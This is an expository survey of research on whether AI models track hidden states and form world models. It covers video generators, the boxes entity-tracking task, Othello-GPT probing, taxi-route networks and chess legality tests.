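People were right about 60% of the time, so their accuracy is a weak standard for judging models. Tung and colleagues argue that the models predict differently from people, since they did worse than people on trials people found easy and better on trials people found hard. But they chose those trials by how well people had done on them. Random guessing would produce the same pattern, because it would score about 50% on both sets. The low correlation between the models' and people's answers is somewhat better evidence. It was 0.12 for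 SlotFormer, compared with 0.37 between two halves of the human group.

In the *PhysMind* results from 2026, GPT-5.5 still did no better than random guessing on the matched pairs.

### Videos that should end differently

Video generators can also be tested on hidden states by asking them for the same event under different hidden conditions. *State World Models* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, October 2026) introduced WorldState-Bench, which has 50 pairs of such requests. Both requests in a pair use the same first picture and action. For example, a player tries to open a chest, which should open only if the player is carrying a key that the picture doesn't show. A generator passes a pair if a language model that accepts video judges that both videos end correctly.

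The best two of the 11 generators, Wan2.2 and MiniMax-H3, each passed 32% of pairs. A generator can pass a pair only if its two endings differ. MiniMax-H3's endings differed in 16 of the 50 pairs, so it must have passed all 16. If the hidden value had no influence and the endings varied by chance, about half of those 16 pairs would have had the endings the wrong way round. MiniMax-H3 therefore did respond to the hidden value in some cases. In each of the other 34 pairs, it produced the same ending twice and exactly one video was right, which brings its total to 66 correct endings out of 100.

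Even so, the benchmark doesn't test whether a generator remembers or infers a hidden state, because the prompt includes the hidden value and the part of the rule that applies. The generator only has to show the consequence. Some failures aren't errors in working out that consequence, since MiniMax-H3 still failed 36% of pairs when Zhang and colleagues also specified the correct ending in the prompt.

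Zhang and colleagues then connected the same generator to a program that stores the hidden values, applies the rules, and specifies what the generator should show. The combined system passed 92% of pairs. The program keeps the record of the hidden state and determines each ending with the same rules that define the correct answer. The 92% therefore measures how reliably the generator can depict that ending. A test of a generator's own record could show the player picking up the key in an earlier clip and leave the key out of the prompt.

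## Do text questions about hidden states require tracking them?

In a text test of hidden states, researchers describe a starting situation, list changes to it, and ask about a fact that follows from the description but isn't stated. The model receives every event in words, so a wrong answer can't come from poor vision.

Suppose Box 1 contains a key, Box 2 an apple, Box 3 a coin and a bell, and Box 4 a cup. Someone moves the apple from Box 2 to Box 3, removes the coin from Box 3, removes the cup from Box 4, and puts a watch into Box 4. What does each box contain now?

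| Box | Correct answer | Copying the starting description | Copying the last mention of the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Key | Key (right) | Key (right) |
| 2 | Nothing | Apple (wrong) | Apple (wrong) |
| 3 | Bell and apple | Coin and bell (wrong) | Coin (wrong) |
| 4 | Watch | Cup (wrong) | Watch (right) |

Copying the last mention gives the right answer for Box 1, which never changed, and for Box 4, which changed twice. It gives the wrong answer for Boxes 2 and 3, so only questions about those boxes test for this heuristic.

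Even those two don't require a running record. For each object, one can count how many times the text puts it in the box, including at the start, and subtract how many times the text takes it out. The counting can be done in any order, and the result is 1 if the object is there and 0 if it isn't. Order starts to matter when the text doesn't name the objects. After "move the contents of Box 3 to Box 1", one has to work out what Box 3 contained at that moment to know what is in Box 1.

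### From beakers to boxes

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, looked for tracked states inside the language models BART and T5. One of their datasets, Alchemy, describes seven beakers of coloured liquid and a series of instructions to pour, drain or mix. They trained a linear probe to read a beaker's current contents from the model's internal representation of the words that gave its starting contents. The probe was right for about 75% of beakers.

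Li, Nye and Andreas also intervened on the representation. They took a text that empties one beaker and replaced its representation of a second beaker with the one from a text that empties that second beaker. If these representations encode the current state, the model should continue as if both beakers were empty. T5's next instruction was compatible with both being empty in 75% of cases, compared with 38% and 29% for the two unaltered texts. They concluded that the models' predictions rest at least partly on an implicit simulation of the situation.

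*Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) reanalysed the Alchemy results and found that most of the questions were trivial. In 62.7% of cases the beaker still had its starting contents, a baseline that the 2021 paper had also reported. In another 24.9%, a beaker that started with liquid ended up empty, which a single instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker" often revealed. The probe was right in 86.8% of these trivial cases but only 3.1% of the others. The intervention had a similar weakness because the second text always drained the beaker, so the swap may have transferred a trace of the word "drain" rather than a record of the contents.

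Kim and Schuster designed their own test, the boxes task, to block such shortcuts. Common patterns in ordinary text, such as eggs ending up in bowls, should not help with the answers, and no single word or phrase should reveal a state. Worked examples and training data should share little vocabulary with the test, and filling new names into a memorised pattern should not solve it. Each of the 2,200 scenarios has seven boxes, up to three objects per box, and 12 random changes. The model must give the exact contents of every box at the start and after every change, which makes 91 questions per scenario. Their baseline was a program that guesses among the objects mentioned in the same clauses as the box.

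They reported accuracy separately for each number of changes to the box, because an overall average can be misleading. For example, in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024), Llama 7B answered 28.7% of all questions correctly, but its accuracy was 97.9% for boxes that had not changed and 4.3% for boxes that had.

In the 2023 tests, GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated the starting description. GPT-3.5 was still right in more than 25% of cases after seven changes to a box. GPT-4 did considerably better, although its accuracy also fell with more changes.

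Kim and Schuster then tested GPT-3.5 on three harder versions of the task. In the first, the worked examples in the prompt used very different words from the test, and accuracy dropped only slightly. The second included instructions to move a box's whole contents. In the third, "the guitar" could mean a red or a blue one, depending on what the box contained at the time. The last two versions are a better test of tracking, since adding up named objects is no longer enough. GPT-3.5 beat the baseline on both, but its lead shrank quickly as changes accumulated. T5 reached near-perfect accuracy on the basic task after training on it, but it made mistakes on these two versions, almost all of them on questions that depended on the new kinds of instruction.

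### Code training and the scores of 2026

The GPT-3.5 models, which OpenAI had trained on large amounts of code, all did better on the boxes task than the GPT-3 models. One of the GPT-3.5 models was not trained on human feedback, so feedback could not explain the difference. Kim and Schuster suggested that models learn to track states from code because a programmer has to know the current value of each variable.

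OpenAI had disclosed little about these models, so Kim and colleagues tested the idea by comparing open models with versions that developers had trained further on code. The extra code clearly helped Llama 2 at 13 and 70 billion parameters, and DeepSeek at 7 billion. It helped Gemma and the smallest Llama 2 only slightly. Further training on mathematics did not consistently help. The best model in the 2024 tests, Code Llama 70B Instruct, scored 64.9% on boxes with at least one change.

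In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) argue that the boxes task makes tracking look harder than it is. They wrote short stories in which someone tidies a room, moving objects between a bag, a box, a basket and a drawer. The model either names an object's final location or assigns probabilities to a correct and an incorrect continuation of the story. People given 40 seconds to read and 15 to answer named the correct location 75% of the time and chose correctly between two options 79% of the time.

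On the test with two continuations, the 410-million-parameter model in the open Pythia family reached human level, and the 12-billion-parameter model scored 89.6%. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B scored close to 100% however complicated the story was. Replacing the objects with invented words or improbable things, such as a volcano, changed accuracy by at most three percentage points, so the models were not relying on where objects usually belong.

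However, the stories are much easier to solve by copying than the boxes task, because they ask where an object is rather than what a container holds. In all 11 example stories printed for the naming task, the answer is the last place the text gives for that object. Drożdż and Heilbron varied how early in the story the object's last move came, which rules out copying the last place mentioned in the story but not the last place given for the object. In three of their example pairs of continuations, the incorrect one names a place that the story never mentions. A small model may therefore succeed because the stories require little tracking.

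Drożdż and Heilbron acknowledge that their study also does not settle whether training on code is necessary, because the open models they studied at different sizes were trained on some code. The two largest models date from 2024, and none of these studies reports a boxes score for a leading model from late 2026.

### Updating a record or assembling an answer?

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal workings of Gemma 2 2B, CodeLlama 13B and Llama 3.1 70B during the boxes task. The main results are for CodeLlama.

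A model that updates a full record as it processes the text should have every object's location available at the end, whichever box the question is about. Tang and colleagues trained linear probes on the internal representation at the last word before the answer. Probes trained to identify which box each object was in, if any, were right less than 30% of the time for objects that the text mentioned, compared with about 12% by chance. Probes trained to detect only whether an object was in the box named in the question were right close to 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

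The model could still have applied the changes one after another, layer by layer, once the question identified the relevant box. The box's earlier contents should then be readable in earlier layers than its final contents, but the probes found no such sequence. They also couldn't read a box's updated contents from the sentence that described the change. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model never updates a record, and instead gathers the relevant information from the whole text in parallel when the question arrives.

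Stronger probes might have found more, as with the video models. The 90% is also weak evidence of a world model, because the model is about to output the contents of the box in question. Tang and colleagues also examined how the model handles each kind of change.

To add an object to a box, the model uses attention heads, components that carry information from one word to another. Early heads link the object to the box number in its sentence. When the question names a box, other heads find the earlier mention of that number and pass on the position of the linked object. Later heads retrieve the word at that position and make the model more likely to give it as the answer. The model handles objects that were in the box from the start in a similar way. It uses mostly different heads in the early stages but encodes positions in the same way.

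The model handles removal differently, by marking the removed object with what Tang and colleagues call a remove tag. The tag makes the object a less likely answer to any question, including those about other boxes. Probes could read the removal both at the object's name and at the box number. When the researchers erased this information at the object's name, the model often gave the removed object as an answer again, but erasing it at the box number had no such effect. The model therefore held information about which box the object had left but did not use it. When an object is moved, the model puts a remove tag on it and also links it to the box it enters.

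A general remove tag works in the original boxes task because each object occurs only once, so an object that leaves its box has left the only place it could be. Tang and colleagues predicted that the method would fail in three situations the original test didn't include, and wrote 300 items for each. The last two columns show how often the model wrongly left the object out.

| Situation | Example | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
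|---|---|---|---|
| The text removes an object from a box that doesn't contain it | The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes contain the same kind of object | There is a pill in Box 0 and in Box 3. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| A removed object returns | Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

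Cancelling the tag at a single layer corrected 59% to 74% of the failures in the first two situations. It corrected only 24% of CodeLlama's failures with returning objects, probably because the model also has to get the order of events right.

The pill example is the clearest evidence. In the hat example, a cooperative reader might assume the writer got the box number wrong and meant the hat in Box 3. The peach example suggests the account is less complete for the larger model, since Llama almost always handled the returning object correctly.

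These models, then, assemble their answers. CodeLlama works out the contents of one box when asked, whereas the tracker in the ball example has an up-to-date position at every moment. Assembly can give correct answers. Counting entries and exits is also a form of assembly, and it would answer all three of Tang and colleagues' examples correctly. CodeLlama fails because it doesn't match each removal to a box.

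A perfect score on the basic boxes task would therefore not show that a model updates a state. Instructions to move a box's whole contents would be a better test, but Tang and colleagues did not include them. They suspect that models have little need to update step by step when the text names every object. Small models trained on permutation puzzles, by contrast, combine changes from layer to layer.

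### Small changes of wording

Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues, in *PRAGWORLD*, tested whether models adjust to small changes in a conversation. They made seven kinds of change:

- negating a statement ("he didn't" becomes "he did")
- replacing one object with another
- swapping two objects
- changing a number
- changing "all" to "some"
- changing "and" to "or"
- adding an odd detail, such as a birthday cake that changes colour when someone claps

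Some changes to the conversation reverse the answer to a yes-or-no question about it, and others don't. Under the strictest measure, robust accuracy, a model gets credit only if it answers correctly for the original conversation and all its altered versions.

Vashistha and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024. On the conversations that the researchers altered by hand, Phi-3.5-mini and Llama 3.1 8B tied for the best robust accuracy, at 49%. The researchers take such scores as a sign that the models' representation of the conversation is brittle.

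The other scores suggest a milder conclusion. Phi-3.5-mini answered 78.6% of the original questions correctly and 74.1% of the altered ones, so the changes made the questions only slightly harder. The published percentages fit 98 originals with about four altered versions each. If a model's errors were independent, these accuracies would give a robust accuracy of only about 24%. Much of the fall to 49% therefore comes from requiring correct answers to all five or so versions of a question.

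Phi-3.5-mini was also about 74% accurate both on changes that reversed the answer and on changes that didn't. A model that ignored the changes would keep giving its original answer and be right on only about a fifth of the reversed questions. Phi-3.5-mini must therefore have used the altered words, but this doesn't show that it updated a state.

Smaller models had a more basic problem. Llama 3.2 1B answered "no" to almost everything, so it was right on 96% of the questions whose answer was "no" but only 11% of those whose answer was "yes".

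Vashistha and colleagues also disabled part of one layer at a time in Phi-3.5-mini. Doing so raised accuracy for seven of the layers, and they suggest that these layers contain misleading signals or shortcuts. But the model favoured "no", so accuracy could have risen only because "yes" became more likely.

### Walk or drive?

A model's constant preference for one answer can be harder to notice when every question in a test has the same kind of correct answer. In February 2026, a question spread on social media asking whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash the car. Most chatbots recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. Answering "drive" does not show that a model noticed this hidden constraint, because a model that always recommends driving would also pass.

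Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, added the missing control. They paired each question with a nearly identical one in which the constraint doesn't apply. For example, a couch is too heavy to carry, but a lamp isn't. They call the first version Active and the second Removed. If p_A and p_R are the probabilities that a model chooses the option the constraint favours in each version, its selectivity is

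S = p_A − p_R

A model that always chooses that option has p_A = 1 and p_R = 1, so its selectivity is 0.

Their benchmark has 100 such pairs. Human raters had to agree on the best action in each version before a pair could go in. In July 2026, all ten models tested applied absent constraints more often than they missed real ones. Five of the results show the range:

| | Constraint applies (p_A) | Constraint removed (p_R) | Selectivity |
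|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first by p_A alone but fourth by selectivity. The human figures are somewhat too high because the same ratings decided which pairs went into the benchmark. Still, a selectivity of 0.8 is far from what a constant preference would produce. The stronger models usually responded to the constraint, but the usual score overstated how reliably they did so.

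The original failure also persisted. When an object had to be at the destination, as at the car wash, the models chose the right action 73% of the time on average, compared with at least 92% for every other type of constraint. They answered "drive" only 46% of the time when asked whether to walk across the street to get new tyres put on a car.

To see how the constraint influences the answer, Li, Zhang and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres in seven open models. For each distance they computed

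s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

which is positive when the model prefers walking. They compared the results with a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. A model that treated the car's presence as a requirement would prefer driving at every distance. Instead, the car-wash curve had much the same shape as the coffee-shop curve and sat lower by a roughly constant amount. Six of the models switched from walking to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, was right even at short distances, but mainly because it had little preference for walking in the first place.

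These curves are consistent with a surface heuristic that weighs distance against a general association between cars and driving. But they describe only immediate answers, because the researchers measured the probabilities before the model wrote any reasoning.

The scoring can also introduce the bias that the pairs are meant to detect. When Li, Zhang and colleagues told an AI judge about the constraint, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the Removed questions as wrong. Without that information, it made no errors.

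### Writing the state down

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In the boxes example, it might write "Box 3: coin, bell, apple" after the first change and "Box 3: bell, apple" after the second. Each step then requires only the latest line and one new change. The model still needs the update rule, but it doesn't have to hold the whole situation internally because the written steps record it.

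Written steps also help with two limits inside the network. Tang and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that a model with a fixed number of layers can follow longer series of changes if it writes out intermediate results. They also found that the link between a removal and its box number weakens as the text gets longer. They suggest written reasoning helps by splitting a long text into shorter stretches, but did not test this directly.

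Models can write down the state and still get it wrong. *Multi-Constraint State Tracking with Negation* (Sar, Puri et al., 2026) tested 14 models, mostly from 2024, on stories that include actions that don't happen, such as "Emma does not place the book on the shelf". Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 54.2% to 58.1%. Telling it to update the state only for actions that took place raised it to 59.3%. People scored 94.3%. In 21% of the written reasoning that led to wrong answers, the models mishandled the negation. Some correctly identified that an action didn't happen, then wrote down a new state as if it had.

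Reasoning also can't help much if the model never writes down the fact that matters. On the 100 pairs from *The Model Says Walk*, an instruction to think step by step changed the selectivity of four models by no more than 0.013 in either direction. DeepSeek R1 and possibly others already reasoned by default, so the instruction may have added little. When a prompt asked the models to imagine that the most important object or place was unavailable, DeepSeek R1's selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53 because it began to apply constraints that weren't there.

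A high score with written reasoning is therefore evidence that the model and its notes together can track a state, but weak evidence about what the network represents internally. The notes do make it easier to test whether the model relies on them. Researchers can change "Box 3: bell, apple" to "Box 3: bell, coin" partway through and check whether the later steps and the final answer follow the altered line. If the answer doesn't change, the model has worked it out without relying on the written record.

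## Do models that predict moves and routes recover the board or the map?

A list of chess moves determines the position on the board without showing it. Likewise, a list of turns determines where a taxi is, and a list of swaps determines the order of a row of objects. Researchers know the true state s_t and the update rule T exactly in these settings, so they can compute the right answer after every step and find two different sequences that end in the same state. A model that tracks the state should treat those two sequences alike, whereas a model that relies on familiar patterns of moves may not. Researchers often train a small network from scratch on such sequences, so they also know all of its training data.

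### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict the next move from the moves so far. The network received each of the 60 playable squares as an arbitrary symbol, so it had to learn even that C4 is next to B4.

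The main version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorizing particular games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every training game that began with it.

They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% for probes on an untrained network. Small neural-network probes got 1.7% wrong at the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

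To find out whether Othello-GPT uses this information, Li, Hopkins and colleagues edited its internal representation until the probe gave a different reading for one square. They then compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board. The edit reduced the average number of errors, counting both illegal moves and missing legal ones, from 2.68 to 0.12. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so remembered positions can't explain the result.

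Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes do work when they classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, because Othello-GPT records ownership rather than colour. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let u be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black when m × u = +1, but a linear probe can't compute colour from m and u because it can only add them, not multiply them.

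### One board from many local rules

In 2024, researchers who examined Othello-GPT's individual neurons argued that it works out the state of the board with a large collection of local rules. One neuron applies the rule that if a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to that player. The rule doesn't cover the same pattern elsewhere on the board. It is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the result. The researchers also found 610 neurons that each detect local patterns making one particular move legal. They thought the network probably has no compact general procedure, but they could not rule one out.

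The network's design gives a reason to expect something like this. An Othello game lasts up to 60 moves, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it can't update the board one move per layer.

The local rules are compatible with the network having an internal record of the board, because they explain how it computes that record. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a two-step process in which the network updates the record and then uses it to predict legal moves. Under Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, such a record counts as a world model if a simple probe can read it, however the network produces it. The rules matter more for reliability, because a collection of local approximations can have gaps, while the real update rule is the same everywhere on the board.

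Othello-GPT becomes less reliable as a game goes on. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1% by the 58th move, although the move it ranks highest is nearly always legal. They also tested whether its internal representation responds to illegal moves, much as a surprise score is supposed to respond to impossible events. Their score compares how far the representation shifts from move to move before and after a given move, and it is high when the shifts become shorter afterwards. An illegal move got a higher score than a legal one about 68% of the time. The score was better at detecting moves that trapped no discs (76%) than moves onto occupied squares (60%), even though the latter break the rules more blatantly. Cao and colleagues did not test whether the network uses what the score detects.

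### Two ways to follow a shuffle

A network with few layers can follow a long sequence without updating a record step by step. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained small language models to give the order of three or five objects after each of 100 rearrangements. The five-object version is a useful test case because many other state-tracking problems can be converted into it.

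Three objects start in the order ABC. Swapping the first two gives BAC, swapping the last two then gives BCA, and swapping the first two again gives CBA. A network that worked through the swaps in order, one per layer, would need as many layers as there are swaps. The researchers found no evidence that any model did this.

Some models instead combined neighbouring steps in pairs, then combined the pairs, and so on:

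((a₁a₂)(a₃a₄))((a₅a₆)(a₇a₈))

Each layer doubles the number of steps covered, so seven layers are enough for 100 steps. The intermediate layers represent the combined effect of several consecutive steps instead of the order of the objects after each step.

Other models began with a shortcut based on parity, whether the number of swaps is odd or even. An odd number of swaps can turn ABC only into BAC, ACB or CBA, so parity rules out half of the six possible orders. It can be computed by counting the swaps, regardless of their sequence. The models then chose among the remaining orders by combining steps as before.

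Li, Guo and Andreas distinguished the two procedures by using probes and by copying parts of the internal representation from one sequence to another. In the models that used the shortcut, a probe could read the parity from fairly early layers, well before it could read the full order. In the other models, it could read the parity only at the final layer or not at all.

Both kinds of model were almost perfectly accurate on sequences of the length they had trained on, so accuracy at that length was not enough to tell which procedure a model used. On longer sequences, models without the shortcut generally stayed accurate, while models with it started to get the order wrong but still got the parity right.

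The order of the training examples alone could determine which procedure a model learned. Models trained first on parity went on to use the shortcut, even pretrained models that otherwise tended to avoid it. New models trained first to predict artificial documents, in which some symbols tended to occur together like words on the same topic, always learned the other procedure. It is not known whether language models use either procedure for ordinary text.

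### Same state, same continuations

A model can have high next-move accuracy even if it has no information about the state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows. Any column that isn't full is a legal move. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 ignores the board, but its next move is legal in more than 99% of positions.

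They therefore test longer continuations, using two principles. Sequences that lead to the same state should allow the same continuations (compression), and sequences that lead to different states should allow different ones (distinction).

A smaller grid illustrates this, with a left and a right column that hold three discs each. The sequences left-left-right and left-right-left both put two discs in the left column and one in the right, so the same continuations are legal after both. The sequence left-right-right leads to a different state, with one disc on the left and two on the right. Either column is still a legal next move, so a test of the next move can't separate the two states. The difference appears two moves ahead, since playing right twice is legal in the first state but not in the second, where the right column has room for only one more disc.

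| Model | Left-left-right and left-right-left (same state) | Left-left-right and left-right-right (different states) |
|---|---|---|
| Counts the discs in each column | Same continuations (correct) | Different continuations (correct) |
| Always allows both columns | Same continuations (correct) | Same continuations (wrong) |
| Never repeats the last column | Different continuations (wrong) | Same continuations (wrong) |

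All three models make a legal next move after each of these sequences, but only the first passes both tests. The second model would get a perfect compression score without storing anything, so neither measure is enough by itself.

Vafa and colleagues take two sequences that lead to different states and find the shortest continuations that are legal after the first but not after the second. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model allows after the first sequence and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are correct. When two sequences lead to the same state, every distinction is an error, so precision serves as the compression score, and a model that makes no distinction scores 1. A model counts as allowing a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1%.

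### Taxis in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the measures to networks trained on taxi routes. Each route starts with a pickup point and a destination, followed by turns such as "north" or "southwest". The networks never received the real map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network trained on shortest routes, one on shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and one on random walks through the city.

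| | Shortest routes | Altered shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Linear probe reads the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction, recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, random detour at 10% of turns | 8% | 3% | 100% |
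| Valid routes, random detour at 75% of turns | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The first network handled detours poorly, even though the first two rows look like strong evidence of a map and 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of its turns with other legal ones, only 69% of its routes were valid. The network trained on random walks handled detours much better. It distinguished different situations almost perfectly, but in half of the compression tests it treated the same situation differently depending on the route that led there.

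The team also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. Their method kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a route could not fit the true map. The resulting map included streets that ran in a different direction from their labels and streets that would have to pass over others. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, the team took correct routes and changed turns at random, at the network's own error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one. However, this control assumes that the network's errors are random, and a network that stops tracking its position correctly will make more systematic errors.

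The 1% cutoff may also distort the distinction scores of the first two networks. A network trained on shortest routes learns to give roundabout turns low probabilities, and the cutoff may count those turns as forbidden. The detour results don't depend on the cutoff, so the weakness is real.

Training on random data also helped in Othello. Vafa and colleagues tested a version of Othello-GPT from *Emergent World Representations* that was trained on championship games, and found that it usually failed to recognise when two openings led to the same board. It also failed immediately when they introduced detours, while the version trained on random games played almost perfectly. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) takes Othello as evidence that language models can learn the rules of a complex system instead of memorising patterns. Vafa and colleagues' results limit that conclusion,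 because whether a model learns the rules depends on the games it is trained on.

The same gap appeared in general language models of the time. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about seating three people when the clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it often accepted different further clues for each, giving it a compression score of 0.21.

### Can a model with a good map get lost?

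A model may have an accurate map and still make illegal turns because it loses track of its position on it. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) argue in *World Modeling in Transformers* that this happens in the random-walk network. They averaged the network's internal representation over many visits to each intersection to get a characteristic pattern for each one. Using these patterns, they could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy.

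The researchers then tried to move the taxi in the network's representation by subtracting the pattern for its current intersection and adding the pattern for another one next to the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network chose the turn that leads to the destination from the new place. It never chose that turn without the edit, and did so in only 8% of trials when the researchers used the patterns of random intersections. The network also represents streets. When the researchers gave it the pattern for an intersection and a legal turn, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew more than any other for 77% of streets.

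According to Beckmann and colleagues, the errors arise because the network represents thousands of intersections in a small part of its representation space, where their patterns overlap. If the signal for the true location weakens, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the network makes a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the true one. This often happens when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. Such situations make up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test on which the published map was based.

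This account also means that a low compression score can occur because the network gets lost during the continuations, even if it had the right location at the start. The researchers examined 146 pairs of routes, with both routes in each pair ending at the same intersection. The network had the right location for both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the compression test. When the researchers lengthened the continuations by moving the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, although the network still almost always had the right location at the start.

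Their reply works only for the random-walk network. In the two networks trained on shortest routes, the same method could reliably identify only 13% and 17% of the intersections. Lost signals also don't explain every failure of the random-walk network. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct location after every move, the share of successful routes in their hardest detour test rose only from 63% to 72%.

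An imperfect map can still be a world model as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define it, because their definition allows for models that work only in some situations. Teleporting the taxi by editing its location inside the network is good evidence of such a model, because a collection of heuristics about turns would have no location to edit. Vafa and colleagues are right that one could not rely on the network for directions in unfamiliar conditions, but that is a different claim. Beckmann and colleagues suggest that researchers stop asking whether a network has a world model and study separately how it represents places, keeps track of its location and chooses a direction.

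Better training reduces the failures. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), Teoh, Tomar and colleagues trained networks on the same random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. An ordinary network trained this way had a compression score of 0.65, and 85% of its routes were valid with random detours at 75% of turns. They also trained a network to predict its own next internal representation from the current one and the next turn, which amounts to training it to learn T. That raised the figures to 0.71 and 95%. A network trained to predict several turns at once also reached 95%, but its compression score was only 0.64, so a network can handle detours better without becoming more consistent by this measure. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports gains on both measures for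 networks trained on shortest routes, though with detours at only 1% of turns.

### Forcing illegal chess moves

Random detours test a model in unusual situations, but they may miss the ones it handles worst. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, searched for those situations deliberately. They trained 24 chess models and had each play Black against a program that always chooses the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. If the model then plays an illegal move, it is not sound, meaning that it does not always continue a legal game with a legal move.

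On ordinary test games, the models with the most training data predicted legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time. At the lowest rate, chance errors would produce at least one illegal move in about 16% of games with 70 replies, but the program forced an illegal move in 97% to 99% of games against the models trained on ten million random games.

A model trained on 16 million human games seemed much safer when play started from openings in its training data, as the program succeeded in only about 38% of games. When Balogh and Jelasity instead began with 30 random legal moves by each player, the program succeeded in 86%. They suggest that the model had learned to make good moves that lead back to familiar positions, which hid the gaps in its knowledge of the rules. In the taxi and Othello results, by contrast, the networks trained on random data looked better from the start.

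Soundness is a very strict standard, and a person playing blindfolded would probably fail it too. A model that makes one illegal move has an imperfect grasp of the rules but may still have a record of the board. Probes often recovered the board more accurately than the models' moves suggested. The researchers also played the models against a program that tried to make the probe's reading of the board as wrong as possible. When a model with plenty of training data made an illegal move against this program, the move was usually also illegal on the board the probe recovered.

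Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the boards their probes decode play no causal role in most of the models' predictions. This may not contradict the Othello experiment, where the successful edits began in the middle layers. Balogh and Jelasity probed the last layer, where a network may already have converted the board into a choice of move.

### Writing out the whole board

Another way to test state tracking is to ask for the complete position. In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the opening moves of real chess games and asked it to write out the board. They then generated random four-move continuations that were legal on GPT-4o's board and checked whether they were also legal on the real one. Counting correct squares would be misleading, because a board missing only a king has 63 of its 64 squares right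 but is not a valid chess position. About 60% of the continuations were legal for the shortest games, which stopped after 5 moves, and about 1.5% for the longest, which stopped after 50. Even so, GPT-4o's next move was nearly always legal. Part of the failure may come from writing out the board, since Harang and colleagues note that the results are sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

*Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) removed that difficulty by training networks to output the position after every move. The benchmark uses ten million human games. Each position has 75 parts, including the 64 squares, whose turn it is and which castling moves remain available. An answer counts only if all 75 are right. Because the networks learn from the correct positions, their record of the board is not emergent in the sense introduced earlier. The benchmark tests whether a network has learned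 the rule for updating the board or only the positions that people tend to reach.

To separate these, Walker and Lyons also test the networks on games of random legal moves, where the rules are the same but familiar openings and typical arrangements of pieces no longer help. Random games also tend to be longer, so they run a second test with random games cut to the lengths of human games. The largest networks, with about 40 million parameters, gave the exact position 99.95% to 99.99% of the time on human games and 96.6% to 99.0% of the time on random games of the same length. On full-length random games, the best result was about 80%.

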